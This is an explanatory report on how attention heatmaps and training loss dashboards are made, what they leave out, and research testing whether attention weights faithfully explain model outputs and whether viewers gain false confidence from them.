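# Attention Heatmaps, Training Dashboards and False Understanding of AI Models

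## What attention heatmaps and training dashboards show, and who uses them

An attention heatmap is a picture of numbers inside a neural network, the kind of program that runs chatbots and recognises images. It shades words, grid cells or regions of an image according to how heavily the network weights them as it computes an answer. A training dashboard is a live page of charts, mainly showing the network's errors as it learns. Engineers use both to find faults in their models. Both also reach non-experts, meaning people without training in machine learning, who may be experts in another field, such as medicine. Researchers can test whether these viewers come to understand the model or only feel that they do.

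### Tokens, layers and training

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The calculation runs in layers, each of which transforms lists of numbers from the layer before and passes them on. Today's large language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer, and *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how one produces text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens, because "empowers" is split into "em" and "powers". Each token is then turned into a list of numbers that encodes both the token and its position in the text. In every layer, attention mixes information between tokens, so that the list for "powers" can include information from the list for "visualization". Another component then transforms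 each list separately. After the last layer, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next one.

Each layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. Each head compares the tokens' lists of numbers and computes its own attention weights, which range from 0 to 1 and measure how much one position in the input draws on another. For any one token, a head's weights add up to 1. An attention heatmap shows these weights as colours.

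Training sets the network's parameters. Developers assemble training data, which for a language model is a large amount of text, and the correct answer at each point is the next token. At each training step, the software runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. For a language model, this is the average surprise at the correct next token. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Developers also hold back some data and never train the network on it. The loss on this data, called the validation loss, indicates whether improvement carries over to examples outside the training data.

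*TensorBoard Scalars*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, describes a small training run in which a network learns to classify images of handwritten digits. The network processes 500 images per step, and 120 steps make up an epoch, one full pass through the training data. Over five epochs, the training loss fell from 0.438 to 0.087. The validation loss, measured on held-back images, fell from 0.204 to 0.084, and accuracy on those images rose from 94.3% to 97.5%. A large language model's run is far longer, but its charts look much the same.

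### What the viewer sees

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) demonstrates BertViz, an open-source tool for visualising attention, on two early transformers, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. The tool's basic view shows the same sentence in two columns, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. A heavier line means a larger attention weight, and colour identifies the head. For the words "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 head links every word to the word before it, while another spreads attention roughly evenly over all the earlier words. When the user selects a token, the tool shades the others by attention weight.

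The larger version of BERT has 24 layers of 16 heads, so every input produces 384 attention patterns. BertViz has a separate view that shows them all as thumbnails. Anyone who puts a single heatmap on a slide has either picked one of these patterns or averaged many of them, and a pattern that works well on a slide may not be typical.

Transformer Explainer, a teaching website that Cho and colleagues built, runs GPT-2 in the visitor's browser. The visitor types a sentence and clicks on the attention component, and a grid fills in with tokens along both sides and each cell in a shade of purple. Hovering over a cell shows its number. The site displays one head of one layer at a time and draws the remaining heads as a stack of cards behind it. More than 490,000 people in over 200 countries have used it.

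On images, the shading appears over the picture, typically in warm colors, such as a red patch over the heart on a chest X-ray.

A loss chart is simpler than an attention heatmap. In TensorBoard, TensorFlow's dashboard, it plots loss against training time, with one line for the training data and one for the held-back data. In a healthy run, both lines fall steeply and then flatten. Users can select earlier runs for comparison, hover to see exact values, and smooth out fluctuations, though according to the tutorial, smoothing can make sudden changes look gradual. Weights & Biases, a commercial platform, offers similar charts and lets users embed them in reports. Teachable Machine, a Google website where anyone can train a small classifier without writing code, has an "under-the-hood" panel that shows accuracy for each class, accuracy and loss per epoch, and a confusion matrix, which is a table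 counting how often the model mistakes one class for another.

### Who the viewers are

Students are probably the largest group of users. *Teachable Machine* (Chen, Pitaru and colleagues, 2020) describes a site built for students, teachers and designers, which had over 182,000 users in 201 countries at that time. One design-course exercise, *Workshop*, has students take screenshots of the panel under three different training settings and explain in a note why each metric came out as it did. This is more demanding than most uses because students have to commit to an explanation that a teacher can question. *Understanding Model Metrics*, a guide for student robotics teams in FIRST Tech Challenge, gives a simpler rule for loss graphs, which is that the line should trend downward and "Values closer to zero are better." The guide also says that the regularization loss graph, which teams are shown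 anyway, is "generally meaningless" for analysing how their model behaves during training.

Managers see the charts second-hand. Weights & Biases advertises its reports as a way to share results with "internal stakeholders" and to "Explain how your model works", though a plot of loss against time explains little about how a model works. Journalists and the general public can sometimes watch a training dashboard live. In December 2024 the AI developer Nous Research streamed the training of a 15-billion-parameter language model on a public website. VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model* described the page, which showed a map of the machines' locations and benchmark scores that updated during the run. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* invites readers to follow later runs on a public dashboard.

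Clinicians have the most at stake. *Closing the gap in the clinical adoption of computational pathology* describes software that overlays tissue slides with coloured heatmaps of a model's results, which pathologists can open from their laboratory's slide system. For *Comparative Analysis of Pathology Foundation Models*, researchers trained models to detect clusters of immune cells in tumour slides and provided attention heatmaps so that pathologists could judge whether the AI was focusing on relevant tissue. In representative pancreatic cancer slides, the bright regions often overlapped with areas that a pathologist considered a match. In head and neck cancer, they also covered ordinary lymph nodes and other immune cells. The researchers did not measure the overlap, and they present the maps as illustrations, not as a validated measure of performance, but a busy pathologist who opens a heatmap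 may never see that caveat.

### What a picture can support

A viewer may draw three different conclusions from one of these displays. The first is that the numbers shown occurred inside the model. The second is that the model gave a particular output because of what the picture highlights. The third is that the model has learned a rule, skill or prejudice and will apply it elsewhere. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate over attention, provides terms for the last two kinds of explanation. It calls an account of a particular decision a local explanation and an account of the model's behaviour as a whole a global one.

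Vig gave GPT-2 the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She" and the same prompt ending in "He". The model continued the "She" version as though the nurse were speaking and the "He" version as though the doctor were. Vig then found an attention head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor".

The heatmap establishes the claim about computation, because it displays the weights that head computed for those two inputs. It does not establish that the head produced the continuations. The small version of GPT-2 that Vig used has 144 heads, plus all the components that are not attention, and later layers may make little use of any one head's output. GPT-2 may well have learned to treat nurses as women and doctors as men, but two sentences are thin evidence of a general tendency, and most of that evidence is in the continuations, which can be read without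 a heatmap. Vig writes only that the pattern "suggests the model may encode gender bias" and notes that attention may be of limited value in explaining individual predictions. Other sources are less precise. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines attention as a mechanism that "indicates the importance of a particular word", and a newcomer who has read that definition will naturally take a dark cell to be a reason for the model's output.

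Loss charts similarly encourage readers to jump from computation to learning. TensorFlow's tutorial also trains a tiny network to recover the line y = 0.5x + 2 from a thousand noisy points. Both losses fall and level off, and the tutorial concludes that the model's metrics are "likely very good!" It then sensibly tests the model. For inputs of 60, 25 and 2, the network returns 32.15, 14.56 and 3.01; the true values are 32, 14.5 and 3.

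But every point behind that chart, held-back data included, had an x between -1 and 1. The curve contains no information about what happens at 60. The network gets 60 right because its two layers have no non-linear step between them, so it can only ever draw a straight line. A network capable of bending could have produced a nearly identical loss chart and gone badly wrong. (The tutorial also prints an "average test loss" that its code computes from the training data, so the labels can slip even in the toolmaker's own documentation.)

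### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for the gap between a model's computation and the reasons given for its output come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. It can be either without being the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

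Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a heatmap to show that a useful heatmap need not be faithful. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation is a sign of a wrong answer. Yet the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model decided. So a study in which heatmaps improve people's decisions does not show that the heatmaps are faithful. Asking people whether a heatmap looks right doesn't show this either, because it only measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

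Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They advise treating heatmaps as claims about which parts of the input mattered and testing those claims, for instance by erasing the highlighted words and checking whether the answer changes.

### Observing and intervening

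Drawing a heatmap is an observation because it records what happened without changing anything, while erasing words is an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions about models by the evidence they need. Questions of association are about what tends to go with what, and observation can answer them. Questions of intervention are about what happens to the output if somebody changes a part of the model. Counterfactual questions are about whether this same input would have led to a different output had the model been different. "Why did it say that?" is at least a question about intervention, so observation alone can't answer it.

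*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applies the idea to a gender question much like Vig's. One test prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The researchers take the probability the model gives to "was screaming", which would make "she" the farmer, and divide it by the probability of "was caring", which would make her the nurse. They then change "she" to "he" and compute the ratio again. The new ratio divided by the old one, minus 1, is the total effect of the pronoun. To find how much of that effect runs through a particular attention head, they leave "she" in the sentence but give the head the attention weights it would have had for "he". The head carries part of the effect if the ratio changes; otherwise its attention pattern made no difference on its own, however striking it looks in a heatmap. Heads may also act together, so the researchers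 intervene on several at once too.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied attention heatmaps from models that answer questions about chest X-rays, and called them "reassuring but not faithful". They divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid, covered one square at a time in grey and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. They then compared the resulting map of which squares mattered with the attention heatmap. For the basic version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, the correlation between the two maps was -0.098 on one collection of X-rays and +0.061 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Because a model might react to the odd look of a covered square, the researchers also tried other fills. None of these produced a positive correlation where the grey squares had not.

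### What counts as false understanding

False understanding here means that a person's confidence in their understanding of a model exceeds their performance on a test of its behaviour or mechanism. In a behaviour test, people might predict the model's output on new inputs, which researchers call forward simulation. In a mechanism test, they might explain what an attention head does or identify which change to the input would alter the answer. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their scores. Psychologists have documented a general tendency to overestimate how well one understands how things work, called the illusion of explanatory depth, so some of the overconfidence may have little to do with AI.

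*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how well participants could predict an AI's decisions and how well they thought they understood it. Participants saw fully or partly correct explanations of the AI's decisions, then predicted its decisions in 20 test trials. With fully correct explanations, 59% agreed or strongly agreed that they understood how the AI works. That figure was 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness, although prediction accuracy had dropped more steeply. Participants' ratings of their understanding tracked their accuracy only among those who had fully correct explanations and also predicted well.

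Confidence ratings alone are harder to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explain a model's decisions, with and without an AI-written explanation. The written explanation raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 and trust by 0.26. It may have taught people something, which would justify their extra confidence, but self-ratings can't show whether it did.

A rating of 4 out of 5 for "I understand this" also has no exact equivalent in quiz marks, so we can rarely say how overconfident one person is. Comparing groups is safer, because if one group feels as sure as another but scores worse, its confidence is out of line with its knowledge. Cho and colleagues found this pattern among people who learned about transformers from a video. The video group rated their understanding about as highly as users of the interactive tool did, but got fewer quiz questions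 right. A viewer who finds a heatmap baffling and says so may do just as badly on the quiz, but this is ordinary ignorance, which the viewer is aware of and can fix by asking someone.

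## How an attention heatmap is made and what it leaves out

A standard attention heatmap shows weights from an intermediate step in the model's calculation, which limits what a viewer can learn from it. It leaves out the later steps, in which the model multiplies those weights by other numbers, adds up the results across dozens or hundreds of heads and passes everything through further layers.

### From scores to weights

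An attention head receives each position in the text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The head multiplies this vector by three tables of parameters learned in training to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a position, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position it can draw on, which in a chatbot's language model are the position itself and the ones before it. It compares a query and a key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. A high total means the query and key match well.

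The head then divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. This keeps large scores from stalling the training. Next comes the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The standard formula covers all positions at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

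Q, K and V stand for the queries, keys and values of the whole text. The softmax part produces a grid of attention weights. A heatmap shows that grid in colour but leaves out V.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 after division by √d. Raising e to those powers gives about 7, 2 and 1, which add to 10, so the weights are about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The heatmap shades the first token darkest.

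### What the values change

The head now multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the products. A real value vector has many entries (64 in the smaller version of BERT), but one is enough to show the problem. Suppose the three tokens' values are 0.1, 2.0 and -1.0.

| Token | Weight (in the heatmap) | Value (not in the heatmap) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
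| Second | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.1 | -1.0 | -0.10 |

The head's output is 0.37. The first token has the darkest cell in the heatmap but affects the output least. Setting its value to zero only lowers the output to 0.30, while doing the same to the second token lowers it to -0.03. The third token pulls the output down, which a heatmap can't show because softmax never produces a negative weight.

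Different weights can give the same output but a very different heatmap. Weights of 0.1, 0.42 and 0.48 again give exactly 0.37, but now the third token is darkest. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that once a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries, there are in general infinitely many sets of weights that produce the same output. A short paragraph is long enough for this to happen in the smaller BERT. So even if a heatmap shows the weights accurately, they could have been quite different without changing the head's output.

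### Putting the values back

The simplest fix is to multiply each weight by the length (norm) of its value vector and shade the cells by the product. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed this and tested it on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. In the three-token example, the products are 0.07, 0.40 and 0.10, so the second token becomes the darkest, as it should. The minus sign is still missing, because a length can't be negative.

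BERT places a separator token between passages, and earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give it very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator, commas and full stops contribute little despite these weights. For the separator, attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of -0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was -0.06. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. An ordinary heatmap would not show these differences in vector length.

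Length alone doesn't show how much a token contributes to the output, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) therefore measures how much each token contributes in the direction of the output. These shares add up to 100% and can be negative. In the example, they are 19%, 108% and -27%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. Leaving out the first token of each text raised this to 44.9%. The comparison is slightly circular because the attention weight is by definition a factor in the contribution. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also ran a removal test, which gives better evidence. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked ones to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted text.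 Across four language models, contribution weights were the best guide to which tokens mattered and raw attention weights were the worst.

### Attention sinks

The first token makes such a difference because most language models give it a great deal of attention, whatever it is. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Researchers call a token an attention sink when it collects far more weight than its content would justify. In a heatmap, the first token's weight appears as a dark stripe down the first column.

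The usual explanation starts with softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. A head that links pronouns to nouns, for example, must still distribute all its attention in a sentence without pronouns. Training seems to solve this by teaching the head to send the surplus to a token where it does little harm. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, while it can't attend to any of them. Its value vectors are also short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, the sink's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. So a weight of 0.7 on a value of 0.1 is close to what routinely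 happens at the start of a text.

In image models, sinks also tend to fall on patches of background, and *BOS Summary* (2026) describes research that found them on uninformative patches in models that combine images with text. A bright spot in an otherwise empty corner of a scan might therefore be a sink, or the model might have picked up on something irrelevant there, such as a hospital's label, and the heatmap doesn't show which.

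The model does depend on sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in most layers of Llama, the model's predictions got steadily worse. The sink's vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, and they think it cancels the drift that builds up from many small, unimportant weights. If they are right, the dark stripe carries almost no information about the meaning of the first word.

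### What a position contains in later layers

The labels along the edge of a heatmap are words, which is reasonable for the first layer, but after that each position holds a mixture of information from different words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients, which measure how sensitive a result is to small changes in the input, to estimate how much of each position in BERT still came from its own word. After one layer, the median was 30.6%. A position's own word usually remained the largest single contributor, so the labels still mean something. But a cell for "bank" in layer 10 may be dark because of information that position took in from "river" several layers earlier.

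Attention rollout is an attempt to trace attention weights back to the original words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) first average the heads in each layer. They then account for the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, by assuming that half of each position's new vector comes from the position itself and half from attention. Finally, they multiply the weights along each route through the layers and add up the routes. If a position takes 80% of its content from a second position, which took 60% of its own from the word "key" one layer earlier, then "key" contributes 48% by that route. A related method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities, so the same route would carry 60%.

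Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer model trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, it should be singular. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed and compared the results with the attention scores. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention's correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, where each position still mostly represents its own word. Much of the error in the last layer therefore came from treating its positions as if they still represented individual words.

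This success has not carried over well to larger models. On a sentiment classifier, Abnar and Zuidema found that neither method correlated above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance. They also warn that in models where positions can attend only backwards, rollout will favour the early tokens unless someone corrects for it. Most chatbots use such models, which already have an attention sink at the start of the text.

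### The rest of the network

Rollout still uses only attention weights, so, like an ordinary heatmap, it misses whatever happens in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately after attention. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, cite evidence that language models store factual knowledge in these layers. They gave a model the prompt "Ice bears live in the", which it completed with "Arctic". They then changed its answer to "Desert" or "Candy Store" by switching individual feed-forward neurons off or on.

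The heatmap also leaves out what the residual connection carries. If the position in the three-token example already held 5.0 before the head added its 0.37, the head would barely change the total, but its heatmap would look the same as if the position had held nothing. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed how researchers explain models that handle several kinds of input. Attention-based methods were the most common, although residual connections carry a significant share of the information and few researchers have examined them closely.

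Attention weights also aren't tied to any particular answer. An image model that sees a dog next to a cat computes one set of weights, so the heatmap is the same whether the viewer asks "why dog?" or "why cat?" An early remedy, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), weights the attention maps by gradients and relevance scores for the chosen answer.

AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), goes further and works backwards through the whole network. It starts with the model's score for one answer and divides that score among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer back to the input. The total should stay the same at every step, apart from small amounts that constant terms absorb. Where attention weights multiply values, AttnLRP gives half of the credit to each. It has other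 rules for softmax, the feed-forward layers and the steps that rescale vectors. The result is a saliency map for one answer that takes into account nearly everything a raw heatmap omits.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP left out word order, because they gave no credit to the signals that encode each token's position. When they included those signals, the heatmaps for images became less fragmented and covered more of the object, and the method did better in tests on both images and text.

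The rules for sharing credit involve choices, though, which can change the picture even when the model does the same thing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a program multiplies 2 by 3 first, equal splitting gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 units of credit. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and replacing any one of the numbers with zero reduces the result from 24 to 0.

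The same researchers removed words one at a time from movie-review sentences and measured how BERT's output changed. Rollout had a correlation of 0.08 with those changes, AttnLRP 0.22 and an older variant, CP-LRP, 0.52. CP-LRP, the best match, gives the attention weights no credit. It treats them as fixed and passes credit only through the values. On longer reviews its lead nearly vanished (0.26 against 0.25). When You and colleagues instead removed words cumulatively, in order of importance, AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the short sentences and slightly behind on the long ones. Because the ranking depends on the test, a claim that one of these methods is more faithful should name the test used.

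Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered for a prediction. Other methods are designed for that purpose, and the gradient-based ones take about one line of code. Their argument seems strong for developers, the audience they had in mind. They acknowledge that erasing a word, as some of these methods do, can produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, and that a list of word scores can't fully explain how a complicated model reached its answer.

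### Choosing a head and a colour scale

The choice of layer and head can determine what viewers see. *Surgery* (2026) shows that in the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the first head of layer 32 has a strong attention sink and the first head of layer 1 has a weak one. A slide with only the layer 32 heatmap suggests that the model attends mostly to the first token. The layer 1 heatmap doesn't give that impression, though both are equally accurate and come from the same model.

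A head that looks striking in a heatmap may also be unimportant. Every head's weights add up to 1, even when its output is negligible. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes experiments in which removing some heads with high attention weights hardly changed performance.

Averaging across heads avoids cherry-picking but hides strong signals. If one head gives a word a weight of 0.9 and eleven others each give it 0.02, the average is about 0.09, and a viewer can't tell that any head weighted the word heavily.

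The colour scale can also mislead. An image model that cuts a picture into 196 patches and spreads its attention evenly gives each patch about 0.5%. Plotting software often stretches the colours to fit the data, so that the lowest weight is blue and the highest is red. A map whose weights run from 0.4% to 0.6% will then look as dramatic as one that runs from 0 to 60%. Sinks cause the opposite problem, since one huge weight makes the differences among the others hard to see. Dropping the first token and rescaling brings out the rest, but in the three-token example this would turn weights of 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.67 and 0.33. Even an expert will find a heatmap hard to interpret without a numbered colour bar and a note on what its maker removed.

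*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) describes a method for image models that makes these choices by rule. The method keeps the heads separate while multiplying across layers. For each head, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the combined weights, then discards every value below a cutoff set a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. It adds up the remaining values, giving more influence to heads with higher peaks. This preserves the strong heads that averaging would dilute and removes the weak attention that covers a typical map. A second version also uses gradients, so that the map depends on the model's answer.

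The filtered maps agree better with people. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the correlation between the map and where viewers had looked rose from 0.41 with rollout to 0.45 with filtering. On a set of busier scenes, where people had pointed with a mouse, it rose from 0.55 to 0.60. But these correlations only measure how plausible the maps are to people. To test whether the highlighted regions mattered to the model, Ayyar and colleagues also deleted them and measured how quickly the model lost confidence. Filtering improved this score modestly on the buildings (from 0.345 to 0.323, where lower is better) and hardly at all on the busier scenes (from 0.324 to 0.323), even though the maps of those scenes agreed better with people.

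The calculation also multiplies head 3 of one layer by head 3 of the next, and so on, although the numbering is arbitrary and nothing in a transformer ties those two heads together. The basic version still omits the values and the feed-forward layers.

### Models that change the picture

Much of the recent research on sinks is about removing them, mainly because they can make training unstable and models harder to compress. Removing them will also change heatmaps. The methods that Su and colleagues survey include versions of softmax whose weights need not add up to 1. One way to do this is to add 1 to the denominator. In the three-token example, the sum would be 11 instead of 10, and the weights would be 0.64, 0.18 and 0.09, with the remaining 0.09 assigned to no token. A head with nothing relevant to attend to could then give every token a low weight, and its heatmap would be pale, which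 is more informative than a dark stripe.

Other designs add a dedicated place for the surplus attention. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an extra token added for this purpose to diffusion language models, which produce text by refining many positions at once. The token draws a large share of the attention in the middle layers and has a much shorter value vector than the other tokens. A heatmap of such a model would still have a dark column, but its label would show that it isn't a word. Some models instead learn an extra key and value that belong to no token. A heatmap that shows only the words then leaves out part of each row's attention, so the weights shown in a row add up to less than the 1 that a viewer might expect.

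Gated attention may be the most misleading of these designs for someone looking at a heatmap. It multiplies a head's output by a gate, which is one or more numbers that the model computes for each input. A gate near zero suppresses the head's output, so the head relies less on a sink. The dark stripe fades, and the heatmap looks much more like a map of meaningful connections between words. But a gate of 0.1 would cut the output in the three-token example from 0.37 to 0.037 without changing any cell in the heatmap.

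## Tests of whether attention weights explain a model's output

A word's attention weight can differ from its contribution to the output, which also depends on the value vectors and every later step in the model. An attention heatmap leaves these out. Since 2019, researchers have argued about experiments on how often this misleads people about working models.

Most of the early tests used a kind of text classifier that transformers have since replaced, built on a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward. These classifiers ran an LSTM over the text in both directions to get one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then gave each hidden state a weight, and the classifier made its prediction from the weighted sum. Each text therefore had one heatmap, with no need to choose among heads. If anything,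 attention had a better chance of explaining the output here than in a transformer with hundreds of heads.

### Agreement with other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested LSTMs on sentiment in film reviews, news topics, tweets about drug side effects and diagnoses in hospital discharge notes. They also included question answering and natural language inference, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

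"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One ranked words by the output's sensitivity to each word (its gradient), with the attention weights held fixed. The other ranked them by how much the output changed when each word was left out. The paper measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and unrelated rankings would give a tau of about 0. A tau of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

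On long film reviews from IMDb, attention had an average tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leaving words out. On a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, the tau with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. The highest tau for any LSTM was 0.47.

Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. The average tau between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, depending on the task. They suspect that the LSTM had lowered the correlation because each of its hidden states can carry information from the whole text, while the heatmap assigns that state's weight to a single word. Later layers of a transformer have the same problem.

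A long text also contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is more or less arbitrary, and these can lower tau. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the rankings from gradients and from leaving words out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, except in natural language inference. Noise should have affected that comparison just as much. They acknowledge that attention may still do well on the top few words, and that there is no principled answer to how high the correlation should be.

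### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether a model's prediction depends on its attention weights by randomly shuffling the weights among the words. They did this 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and took the median change in the output. For many texts the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

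For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that highlight no word in common. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum.

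One example is a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave it a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the heatmap highlighted "waste". The search found alternative weights that highlighted "was" instead but still produced a probability of 0.01. Someone who saw the original heatmap would have felt sure of the reason for the prediction, but the alternative would have puzzled them.

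Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted from a discharge note that the patient was diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and the search was less successful at finding alternative weights. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words strongly indicate diabetes. When a note has no such words, the model can spread its attention almost anywhere and still predict that the patient isn't diabetic.

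### Removing the highest-weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They ignored any mixing of information in earlier layers and tested only whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the rest of the model. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings attached to IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the main version of these classifiers, the last attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences.

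Serrano and Smith set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the model's answer changed. For comparison, they did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they give for each combination of outcomes.

| Texts | Answer changed after removing the top sentence | Answer changed after removing a random sentence |
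|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDb | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the model's answer more often than removing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But removing that top sentence left the answer unchanged in more than 85% of texts, even though the model usually had ten sentences or fewer to work with. This is partly because a question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

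Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, until the model's answer changed. A good ranking should require few removals. Ranking by attention usually worked better than a random order, but often worse than ranking by gradients, which measured how sensitive the model's confidence was to each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In some models that weighted individual words, much of the text had to be removed before the answer changed, whichever ranking was used. The three darkest words in a heatmap from such a model would have explained very little of its answer.

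When Serrano and Smith removed the component that mixes information between words, answers changed after far fewer attention weights were removed, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for models that process each word separately. The test doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, though. A chatbot has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and almost any interference can change which one ranks first, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the removed weights were important.

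### Whether the model needs attention at all

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights. They repeated much of Jain and Wallace's LSTM work on six of the binary classification tasks and added controls.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest control was a model that had to give every hidden state the same weight in both training and testing. They scored models by F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Uniform weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. On short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), F1 fell only from 0.831 to 0.822, and on one of the news tasks from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model does just as well without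 learned attention, shuffling the weights is unlikely to do much damage. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news tasks.

This is a fair criticism of the earlier experiments, but it doesn't help someone reading a heatmap, because heatmaps look the same whether a model relies on attention or barely needs it.

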